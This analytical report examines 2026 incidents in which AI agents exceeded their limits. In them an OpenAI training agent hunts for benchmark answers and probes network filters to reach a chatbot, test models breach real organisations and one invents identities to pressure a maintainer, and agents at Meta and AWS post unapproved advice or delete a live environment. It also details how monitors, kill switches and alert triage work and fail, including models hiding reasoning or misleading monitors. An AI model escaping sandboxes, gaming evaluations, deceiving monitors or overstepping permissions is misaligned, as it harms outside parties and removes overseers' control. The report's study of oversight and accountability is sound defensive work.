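An incident on 20 September, another Sunday, soon tested the new rules. An agent in a training run had to identify the person behind a blog post from a few clues. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) is a news agency's summary of OpenAI's report on what followed.

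When the search tool returned unrelated results, the agent guessed that its question came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in the benchmark's files. It then tested the network until it found a gap in the filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot. After the chatbot answered that the capital of France is Paris, the agent sent it 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from its task.

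The detection system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Both figures come from OpenAI.

The run should have halted automatically but did not, and staff became confused about whether it should stop. Someone ended it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert, five times the 30-minute limit that OpenAI had announced a month earlier. That limit applies only to alerts of the highest priority, and OpenAI does not say whether this was one. If it was, staff broke the rule; otherwise, the system ranked a real escape to the internet too low.

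The automatic stop itself may be one source of the confusion. A responder who expects the system to halt anything serious may assume that a run still going is minor. If so, adding an automatic stop makes people slower to act when it fails, unless the instructions say that a run can be serious even if the system hasn't stopped it.

OpenAI's written case for the run's safety, as the company summarizes it, had also not covered stopping the run. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. The second held for this agent, but detecting an escape is only useful if the run is then stopped.

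*OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reported that OpenAI found other agents that had reached outside services by the same kind of route. The monitoring had not flagged all of them at the expected severity. In some cases, an agent's failure to get the information it wanted had counted as evidence that it had failed to get out, although its requests had left the closed environment. This mistakes the alert's purpose, since the boundary is broken whether or not the agent gets a useful answer.

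### Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system is connected to every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how jobs are registered and stopped. A researcher who starts a job that involves an agent must link it to an approved safety case, the written argument that the activity is safe enough to go ahead. The job's code requests an identifier from Control Room and sends it to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, each time the job needs model output. The engine checks with Control Room before the model produces anything. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier. Control Room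 then marks the job as terminated, and the engines reject all its later requests.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache that stores recent permissions for a short time, because checking every request separately would put a heavy load on one service. A job can therefore keep using a stored permission briefly after someone has withdrawn it. OpenAI says it is working to cut the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the stop in the inference engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and constantly change it, and a stop that depended on that code would fail whenever the code had a fault. The company uses only a few kinds of engine, so a check placed there covers every job. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that one job may use several models on different engines, and one engine may serve several jobs. Shutting down an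 engine would therefore interrupt other people's work and might leave the problem job running elsewhere. With the identifier, staff can stop one job on every engine without interrupting the others.

The job identifier also partly fixes the attribution problem that the shared login caused, because it ties every request for model output to one job. It does not label an agent's actions on a file store or another company's website, so those services still need their own record of who did what.

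Stopping the model's output also doesn't necessarily stop the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying process may keep running after Control Room has withdrawn its permission. The process can no longer get output from a model, but a program the agent started earlier would not need any. In July the agents left a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new instructions every five seconds. Stopping the model's output at OpenAI would have ended the instructions, but someone at Hugging Face would still have had to find and remove the script.

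If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject every request until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. According to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*, they do so even if someone has sabotaged the service. At the time of the announcement, the rule applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

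The drawback is that a fault in one service can now halt the company's research, which gives researchers with a deadline a reason to run an engine outside the system. OpenAI seems to expect this. It continuously uses agents and ordinary scripts to search its machines for engines started without Control Room.

Clubic reports that OpenAI now lets its monitoring model stop a job without asking anyone if the case is serious enough. This seems right for a stop, by the same logic as Goujon's rule that one party may restrict but two must approve. But someone must still be accountable for where the threshold is set, and events in September showed that it can be unclear whether the program or the responder made a decision.

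Control Room would have prevented only part of the delay in the September incident. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to stop, and most of the two and a half hours seems to have passed before anyone gave it. Diario TI notes that OpenAI cites the September case as a success for its monitor but doesn't explicitly present Control Room as the remedy. The monitor's new authority to send the order is more relevant, if it works next time.

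### A replay of July

OpenAI also tested the new monitors by replaying the recorded activity of the July agents. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. In August the company had said only "more than a day".

The result depends on which event counts as the escape. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt package store just after midnight on 8 July, about three days before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems. An interval of a little over 30 hours fits much better with a later event, on the night of 9 July, when an agent took control of the machine around its sandbox and then got past the network controls. If the interval starts there, the alert would have come almost two days after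 the agents first reached the outside. This is an inference from the published times, and OpenAI may have replayed only some of the runs.

The result also calls for caution because OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it had already studied in detail, and no outside body has published a validation. A replay also cannot test the responders, because nobody has to decide how to act on the alert, and that decision is what went wrong in June.

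The September alert is better evidence, because the agent took a route the company had not foreseen. But it is a single case, and it became known because the monitors caught it. An escape the monitors missed completely would not appear in OpenAI's figures unless someone found it by other means.

### How many alerts people can read

The rule that staff must clear an alert or pause the activity depends on alerts being few, which is hard to achieve. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the harmless ones.

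The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful sessions and raises about 500 false alarms on the other 99,990 (0.005 × 99,990). Staff therefore receive about 509 alerts a day, of which fewer than one in fifty are real. Reading them at 10 minutes each takes about 85 hours, the full working day of ten or eleven people.

A responder who dismissed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time. Real problems are rare among the alerts, which statisticians call a low base rate. The danger is that responders learn to treat alerts as noise and then miss a real problem.

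The table shows the effects of different improvements to the monitor. In the last row, a second reviewer checks every alert before a person sees it, keeps 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 98% of the false ones.

| Monitor | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Hours of human review | Harmful sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, false alarms on 0.5% | 9 | 500 | 85 | 1 |
| Catches 99%, false alarms on 0.5% | 9.9 | 500 | 85 | 0.1 |
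| Catches 90%, false alarms on 0.05% | 9 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Catches 90%, false alarms on 0.5%, with a second reviewer | 8.6 | 10 | 3 | 1.4 |

The review workload depends almost entirely on false alarms, so catching more of the harmful sessions does not reduce it. This is the argument for OpenAI's layered monitors. Adding a second reader can cut 85 hours of review to about three, but misses roughly one more harmful session every two days. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed session can be, which management should judge rather than whoever tunes the monitor.

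The 30-minute rule would be unworkable at the alert rate in the first row, where an alert would arrive about every three minutes, day and night. If staff failed to clear one in ten alerts within 30 minutes, they would have to pause about 50 jobs a day, at least 41 of them harmless. Researchers would soon press for a looser rule or a higher threshold. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to restrict the rule to its highest-priority alerts, but the rule then depends heavily on the automated ranking, which went wrong in some of the cases found after September.

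If the probes miss one harmful session a day, the random 5% sample will include one of those sessions about every 20 days. That is slow for catching a particular agent, but useful for learning over months what the probes miss. The sample works better when many agents misbehave in the same way. With 20 such sessions, the chance that it includes at least one is about 64%, and with the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board it would have been close to certain.

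### What a monitor cannot see

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning depends on the model writing that reasoning down. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that writes that it is about to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without saying so.

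The July agents were easy to monitor in this sense because, when some of them tried to deceive the program that scored their answers, for instance by erasing or altering parts of their own message logs, they wrote about it quite openly. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that its monitors see, and it found little sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers. The agents' openness may explain much of the current monitors' success in the replay.

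If a model loses reward whenever a monitor finds something incriminating in its reasoning, it may learn to leave that part out and do the same thing anyway. OpenAI devotes part of its October account to monitoring agents without giving them this incentive. The company then has to watch for conduct it could otherwise try to train away. Penalising the conduct itself doesn't always prevent it either, as OpenAI said that in the September run the reward signal was already correctly penalising what the agent did, but the agent still did it.

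The first three layers are also limited because, as the published accounts describe them, they start from one agent. The reviewer reads one agent's recent context and the investigator reads one agent's history. Singh's worry about reviewing one task at a time applies here too, since a note asking for a file may look harmless in any single transcript. The network records in Layer 3 should help, but only for the workloads that OpenAI treats as sensitive. The company has said that unauthorised coordination between agents will be one of the triggers for escalation, but it is less clear whether the layers can recognise it.

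Outside OpenAI's own research, the power to stop an agent also depends on how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, separates three cases:

- If the customer's requests carry information that links them into one conversation, the system can recognise a continuation and block it.
- If they carry no such link, the customer can receive an alert, but nothing stops automatically.
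- An older interface, Chat Completions, falls outside this monitoring, although other safety checks apply.

Stopping an agent requires something that connects its next request to its last one. Without that link, a halted agent looks like a new customer when it sends another request. Inside the laboratory, the job identifier is the link. In the second and third cases, the company that deploys the agent has to provide the stop.

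### Who approves, who restarts and who checks

Of the seven questions, those about monitoring, alerts and stopping a run have much clearer answers now than in July. OpenAI has had more trouble with decisions that take longer than half an hour.

In its August report, OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights for misalignment incidents". These rights cover pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, containing the damage, notifying affected parties and approving restoration. It also promised a severity scale to determine which behaviour must be escalated to whom. Both promises were meant to extend an existing incident plan, and 25 days later staff were unsure whether to stop the September run. According to Mediafax, OpenAI then revised its intervention procedures again.

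OpenAI has made its approval process more formal. Every research job that involves an agent needs an approved safety case, and a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it moves to use by the public. The change matters for models like the one behind most of the July activity, which had no launch review ahead of it because OpenAI never intended to release it.

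Safety cases can fail by assuming that a control works, as the September one did. Because that assumption was written down, OpenAI could identify the two sentences that were called into question when the agent reached the chatbot. Every other run that relied on them became doubtful at once, so the company paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models. On 6 July, by contrast, staff had repaired a server and tests resumed the next day.

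The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, sits above the teams. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. If the group wanted to keep a model paused and the leadership disagreed, the leadership would prevail, subject to any later action by the committee.

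The framework also had a gap that included the July tests. It focused on whether a model was safe to deploy, and required safeguards during development only for models that reached Critical, the highest capability level. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

According to OpenAI's November description, the company's determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The description doesn't specify which determinations reach either body. Routine cases might stay with the teams while hard ones, such as an escape from a sandbox, are escalated, but a published threshold would be needed to make this clear.

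OpenAI's restart after September went better than the one after July, at least in form. OpenAI said in advance that it would first confirm the gap was closed and test its own system with further attacks. It also declined to continue training the model involved and said it would start a new run instead. Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company judged for itself whether it had met its conditions, and its public statements attribute the decisions to OpenAI without naming a person who signed off.

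A stop in Control Room applies to one identifier, which makes the question of restarting more pressing. If a researcher could register the same experiment under a new identifier with the old safety case, the block would last only until someone wanted the job back, like the paused coding agent that its developer restarted at nine in the morning. For the stop to hold, the incident has to suspend the safety case as well as the job, and someone other than the researcher has to approve the new safety case.

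To check its monitors, OpenAI tests them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits samples of its internal traffic, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. Of the internal bodies, only the board committee does not answer to the company's management. Outside evaluators have examined parts of the earlier monitoring, but Clubic found that no independent organisation had published a check of Control Room. CIOL pointed out that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those stops began with a false alert.

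## Who set the limits in tests run with outside evaluators

OpenAI ran its July tests on its own machines, so one company owned the model, the sandbox and the logs. Laboratories also use outside firms, which offer more varied scenarios and more independent results. The laboratory then supplies the model, and the firm supplies much of the environment. Each sees part of what happens and can easily assume the other has checked the rest.

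By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had each confirmed that at least one of its models broke into outside systems during tests involving Irregular, a start-up that builds test environments for AI laboratories. In a typical exercise, known as capture the flag, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a hidden piece of information. The test machines had internet access, although they were not supposed to.

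### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could look for the hidden information. The environment belonged to Irregular, and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies had left the internet connection open.

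Anthropic wrote the agents' limits, and the main one was a claim about a network that another company had set up. Neither company knew the claim was false. Anthropic does not explain the misunderstanding or say who should have confirmed the network setting.

Irregular made a separate mistake over the name of a fictional company in one exercise. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm says it believed no real entity had that name, and it blames "human oversight" for the overlap with a real domain. In four runs, a model that could not reach the fictional company found the real one and took data from it.

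Nobody monitored these runs live. Anthropic had removed the filters and monitoring that accompany its released models, for the same reason as OpenAI, and for most tests it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to catch it.

Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. It began reading old transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it told Irregular and contacted the three organisations. The two it reached had noticed nothing. The oldest incident dated from April.

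In a September follow-up, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident that its earlier search had missed, which happened in January in another Irregular test. To save time, the company had used an AI agent to search some 141,000 transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August, about seven months after the incident, because they were collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer reading, and found nothing else as serious.

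### Meta and Google

Meta has said much less. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited people familiar with the matter who said that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had entered another company's systems and changed them. A spokesperson confirmed a breach on 5 August. The explanation, reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, attributes the internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". It does not cover who wrote the model's instructions, whether anyone was watching or who noticed.

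Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. During a test in May, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies. One of them had the same name as the fictional target, as Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reported. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that Google made sure the three companies knew and worked with its partner on changes to the tests, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

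Google's statements do not make clear who noticed or when. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Irregular told all the affected laboratories in late July, roughly two months after the test. Anthropic had told Irregular on 27 July. Most likely, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old records, Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular then alerted the others. If so, Google learned what its own model had done because of a competitor's search, though it may have known earlier.

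Google also said that it had no need to announce the matter, because Gemini stopped itself each time and the safety checks had worked as intended. But the check that worked was the model's own restraint, which took effect only after the model was inside a real company. A model can also stop by luck. An internal research model at Anthropic also stopped when it identified its target as real, but it carried on attacking in most of the reruns that Anthropic started from earlier points in the transcript.

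### Irregular's account

When Anthropic disclosed the breaches, Irregular said only that its investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's openness, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A week later, it stressed that the breaches were not a "sandbox escape" and that it had no "current open issues," according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular conceded in its post-mortem that it had "unintentionally" given the models internet access, but argued that fully testing their abilities requires it, CyberScoop reported.

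That argument is reasonable, and it also suggests how the error could arise. A firm that needs the connection open for some tests and closed for others has to get the setting right every time.

OpenAI described a similar breach in an Irregular test of one of its models. It said Irregular had paused the evaluations, added safeguards to the environment and told OpenAI about related incidents at other laboratories. Irregular also plans a white paper on running such tests safely. One critic, Woodward, complained to The Record, a cyber-security news site, that the firm's post gave no dates, did not say who was responsible for the fixes and offered nothing an outsider could check. He is right about responsibility, because without names a customer cannot tell who at Irregular now confirms that a network is closed. Irregular's Nevo told CTech that "we still have a lot to improve."

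### AISI's runs with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own tests in its own environment. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and, with the developers' agreement, switched off the filters that block hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who maintained it. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

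AISI had set no limits on what the agents could do online. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI's technical report lists this among five possible factors. AISI explained that instructions setting such limits had not seemed clearly necessary for models whose developers had trained them to behave well. As the operator, AISI was in effect relying on the developers' training as one of its limits.

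On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and AISI says a monitor built for the test could have flagged or blocked them sooner. It helped that one organisation held both the network records showing the unusual traffic and the transcripts showing what caused it.

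The public statements about the four cases give these answers:

| | Anthropic | Meta | Google | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set up the network? | Irregular, after a misunderstanding with Anthropic | Irregular | Irregular | AISI |
| Did anyone intend internet access? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Who wrote the agent's limits? | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | AISI, which set none for the internet |
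| Who was watching live? | Nobody | Not stated | Not stated | AISI's general security monitoring |
| Who noticed? | Anthropic, in old transcripts | Not stated | Not stated | AISI's security team |
| How long did it take? | Up to seven months | Not stated | Possibly two months | Up to three days |

### Does the developer answer, or the operator?

A developer can be held responsible for its model wherever it runs, or the operator of the test environment can be held responsible for what gets out of it. Meta relied on the second view in its statement. Anthropic acted on the first when it wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone," but this was a way of organising repairs, since the same post says that many factors contributed.

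The Irregular cases are the best evidence for the operator view. Four laboratories trained their models separately, and a model from each got out through Irregular's tests. Closing the connection would have prevented every breach, whatever the models were like. Only Irregular was in a position to see that the fault affected several customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the incidents reflect a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not separate model failures.

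This is right about how the models got out, but it doesn't excuse the laboratories. Anthropic had the transcripts of the January runs and could have read them at any time. It also left the boundaries of the exercise out of the prompt, and it has since said that stating them clearly would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

The AISI runs support the developer view better. All seven models worked under AISI's rules with the internet on, so the network cannot explain why they behaved differently. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 35 runs and the other 2 actions, both in one run. The remaining five models took no such action in their 44 runs.

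The comparison is rough, however. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents picked up accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Weaker models may have lacked the skill rather than the inclination. In some runs, AISI also mistakenly gave the agent a prompt that led it to believe no permitted solution existed.

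Anthropic's later analysis strengthens the case against the developer. In July the company called its incidents closer to an operational failure because, it said, the models believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Accurate information about the network might therefore not have been enough to stop it.

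An operator could hardly have known this about the model. Anthropic did not know it either, because its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution. But Anthropic, unlike the operator, could have run such a test before handing the model over.

Both views are therefore right, but about different tasks. Closing the network would have contained a reckless model, and a more careful model would have stopped when it found the network open. The two parties should divide accountability for the test instead of sharing all of it. The developer can be accountable for whether a model is fit to run without its usual filters, and the operator for whether the environment matches its description.

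That still leaves the task that failed in Anthropic's tests, which was checking that the prompt described the network correctly. A sensible rule would require the operator to test the connection, let the developer withhold the model until it has seen the result, and allow either party to stop a run on its own. Dividing responsibility by layer, as the cloud industry does, would not have produced this rule, because the prompt belonged to one company and the network to the other.

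Reid and colleagues observe that organisations working together under agreed rules each give up control over the whole. Laboratories and their evaluators had given up that control without enough agreed rules, for example on warnings. Anthropic stopped its own cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days before a Claude model began attacking real targets in AISI's tests. Neither AISI's public summary nor Anthropic's posts of July and August mention any warning to AISI. Even without one, AISI could have reconsidered its open connection, because OpenAI's disclosure had been public since 21 July. AISI concedes that it was too slow to revisit a risk it had accepted with earlier, weaker models.

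### What Anthropic changed by 31 August

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that both had resumed by the end of August under new rules. Every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices:

- The environment has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
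- The partner first has the model try to escape, under close human supervision, and confirms that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
- A monitor that knows the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model goes beyond it.

Under the rule on prompts, partners should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." This small change would have mattered. If somebody misconfigures the network, the claim about access becomes false and the model may reason from it, but the instruction still applies.

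For several weeks, Anthropic also paused the higher-risk environments used for reinforcement learning on unreleased models. It told Axios that the pauses gave it time to introduce live monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or an improved monitor.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reassigned some researchers and paused most new product features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports the transfers as ongoing, alongside the training pauses. By Anthropic's account, the effort began in early April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. It was therefore not a response to the July findings, and it did not prevent the problem. Anthropic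 says this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all."

### Which of the seven questions have answers now

Under the new rules, a live monitor watches the agent in Anthropic's own tests. It blocks a suspect action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic replayed its incidents and found that the monitors caught them reliably, though the company was testing its own tool.

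Another Anthropic monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, did worse. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But with the internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it was causing. OpenAI's main worry was that a model might stop writing down its intentions, whereas Mythos 5 wrote a great deal and misled the monitor. Partners would benefit from having one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that is given only the actions and network activity.

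The monitor may stop a run without waiting for anyone. It is also clearer who owns the environment, since the partner must try to break its own sandbox before using it.

Internet access is now off by default, and Anthropic will work with a partner to decide whether a test that needs it can go ahead safely. The guidance also says the network setting "should be verified before every evaluation begins," but not who should verify it. In context it probably means the partner. Because there has already been a misunderstanding over this setting, the guidance should state that explicitly.

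The alert goes to "a human," but the rules don't specify whether that person works for the partner or for Anthropic. In an overnight run on the partner's machines, the partner's staff could isolate a machine, while Anthropic's could cut off the model. The rules also don't specify who decides whether a halted test may restart. Anthropic decided when outside testing as a whole could resume, which suggests that the developer makes the final decision, but a partner could read the practices as allowing it to restart a single run itself.

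Anthropic has reported that its automated reviews flagged some training environments as flawed, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

For its review of the four incidents, METR has access to Anthropic staff and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. The review covers past runs. In July Anthropic also promised more rigorous assurance work with the vendors it relies on, but the August practices do not specify who will check that a partner follows them.

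## Agents on a company's own live systems

The agents in the July breaches were being tested, and the people running them knew the agents could hack. Most agents inside a company do more routine work for ordinary staff, such as answering a technical question or fixing a fault. They often work on live systems that colleagues and customers are using. An agent there can do damage without breaking into anything, by giving bad advice or using permissions it was given.

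### A wrong answer on Meta's forum

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. According to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which drew on internal messages and an incident report, the agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

The answer was wrong, and the employee who had asked the question acted on it. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, this set off a chain of events that gave some engineers access to systems they had no permission to see, which held sensitive company and user data. The access lasted about two hours, and Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, the second-highest grade on its scale.

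None of the published accounts identifies who or what detected the breach. It could have been an automated alert, a colleague who saw files they shouldn't have had access to, or the employee who had made the change. Meta's internal report mentioned other problems that contributed to the breach, but the press accounts do not specify them. A source told The Information there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access. Engadget suggested this may have been luck.

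Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question." A person did make the technical change, but the agent also acted when it posted, without being asked, to a forum that colleagues rely on. If it had returned its analysis only to the engineer, the engineer could have read it before anyone else did and might have caught the mistake.

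### An outage at AWS

The Financial Times reported on 20 February 2026 that an agent had contributed to an outage at Amazon's AWS in mid-December 2025. Its four sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment," and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

Amazon replied within a day. It confirmed a disruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, and said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The Decoder reported that the service failed in only one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. Amazon also acknowledged to the Financial Times that AI tools were involved, but called this a "coincidence." Its published reply does not mention the deletion, so that detail rests on the newspaper's anonymous sources.

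The newspaper's sources also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool. Amazon told the paper that the outage had not affected a "customer facing AWS service," and in its published reply called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false." Too little is public about the outage to draw conclusions from it.

Amazon blamed the December outage on a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before it acts. The permissions explain how the agent could do so much, but not why nobody stopped it. Amazon has not said whether the engineer approved the change or the request for approval did not appear.

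Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. They also said that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although such changes normally require one. Kiro's request for authorisation doesn't replace that approval, because it goes to the developer who set the agent to work.

### The disputed rule on senior sign-off

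Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, including an outage of about six hours that kept shoppers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes conflicting accounts of the incidents. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a staff meeting. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

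Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon offered this as reassurance, but the incident closely resembles one at Meta the same month.

It is unclear whether Amazon then introduced a new approval rule. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who oversees the retail site's infrastructure, told staff in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes, according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

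Both could be accurate if the company changed the plan in Treadwell's note, or if the new checks cover risky changes of every kind. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* fits the second possibility. It reports that internal documents described a temporary tightening across roughly 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, without singling out AI. Amazon has confirmed only one rule, the mandatory peer review for production access (access to live systems) that AWS introduced after the December outage.

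### Whose error it was

Meta and Amazon both held a person responsible. Meta said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, because a footer labeled it as such and the employee's own reply in the thread showed that they knew. Its spokesperson said an engineer who had "known better" or made other checks would have avoided the incident. Amazon called the December outage "user error, not AI error."

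Critics say that the companies had designed a process in which one person's decision was enough. The two views assign different duties:

| | If the user made the error | If the process was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Person who used the agent | Should have checked the advice or the permissions, and needs training or a reprimand | Must still check, but answers only for that step |
| Owner of the service | Did their part if the system worked as configured | Answers for letting one account delete the service or open the data |
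| Manager | Trains staff and enforces the rules | Answers for accepting a single check and for pressing staff to use the tools |

Blaming the user has some merit. A company that gives an engineer powerful access expects care, and people who can blame the agent will probably check its work less. Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI. Gizmodo granted that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that a person had not made this one. That is a weak answer, because one outage can't show whether agents make such errors more often than people. Amazon's claim is not much stronger, since it has published no comparison of how often agents and people make harmful changes.

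Docker makes a better objection, though it sells software for isolating programs and so has a commercial interest in making it. It describes the real cause as a "structural decision" to give an agent a human operator's permissions in a system that had relied on a colleague asking whether the operator was sure. Companies can tolerate giving people broad permissions partly because people rarely use them in full. An engineer who can delete a live environment knows that customers are using it and will usually hesitate before doing so, but nobody had established that Kiro would.

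Amazon's argument that any tool or person could have caused the outage also weakens its conclusion of user error. If the argument is right, the weakness was in an arrangement that let one action go through unchecked. The phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that the engineer had not meant to have those permissions. Amazon does not say who configured the role, so the "user" in "user error" may have been someone other than the engineer.

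The company's fixes fit the critics' view better than its statements do. AWS added peer review as well as staff training. After the March outages, Amazon said its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have," which is consistent with the critics' view except for the word "user."

Responsibility is harder to assign in the Meta case. The employee could have asked a second colleague before changing who could see sensitive data. But they had posted the question because they did not know the answer, so "known better" is a strange standard to apply to them. A footer that warns readers about a bot leaves all the checking to the reader, who may be the person least able to do it.

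Blaming the process can also go too far. Some process lies behind every mistake, so a firm that always blames the process will hold nobody responsible for carelessness. A useful test is whether an equally competent colleague in the same position could easily have done the same thing. In December the answer was probably yes, because another engineer with that role would have had the same power and needed no second approval. For Meta, the answer depends on those unspecified further problems.

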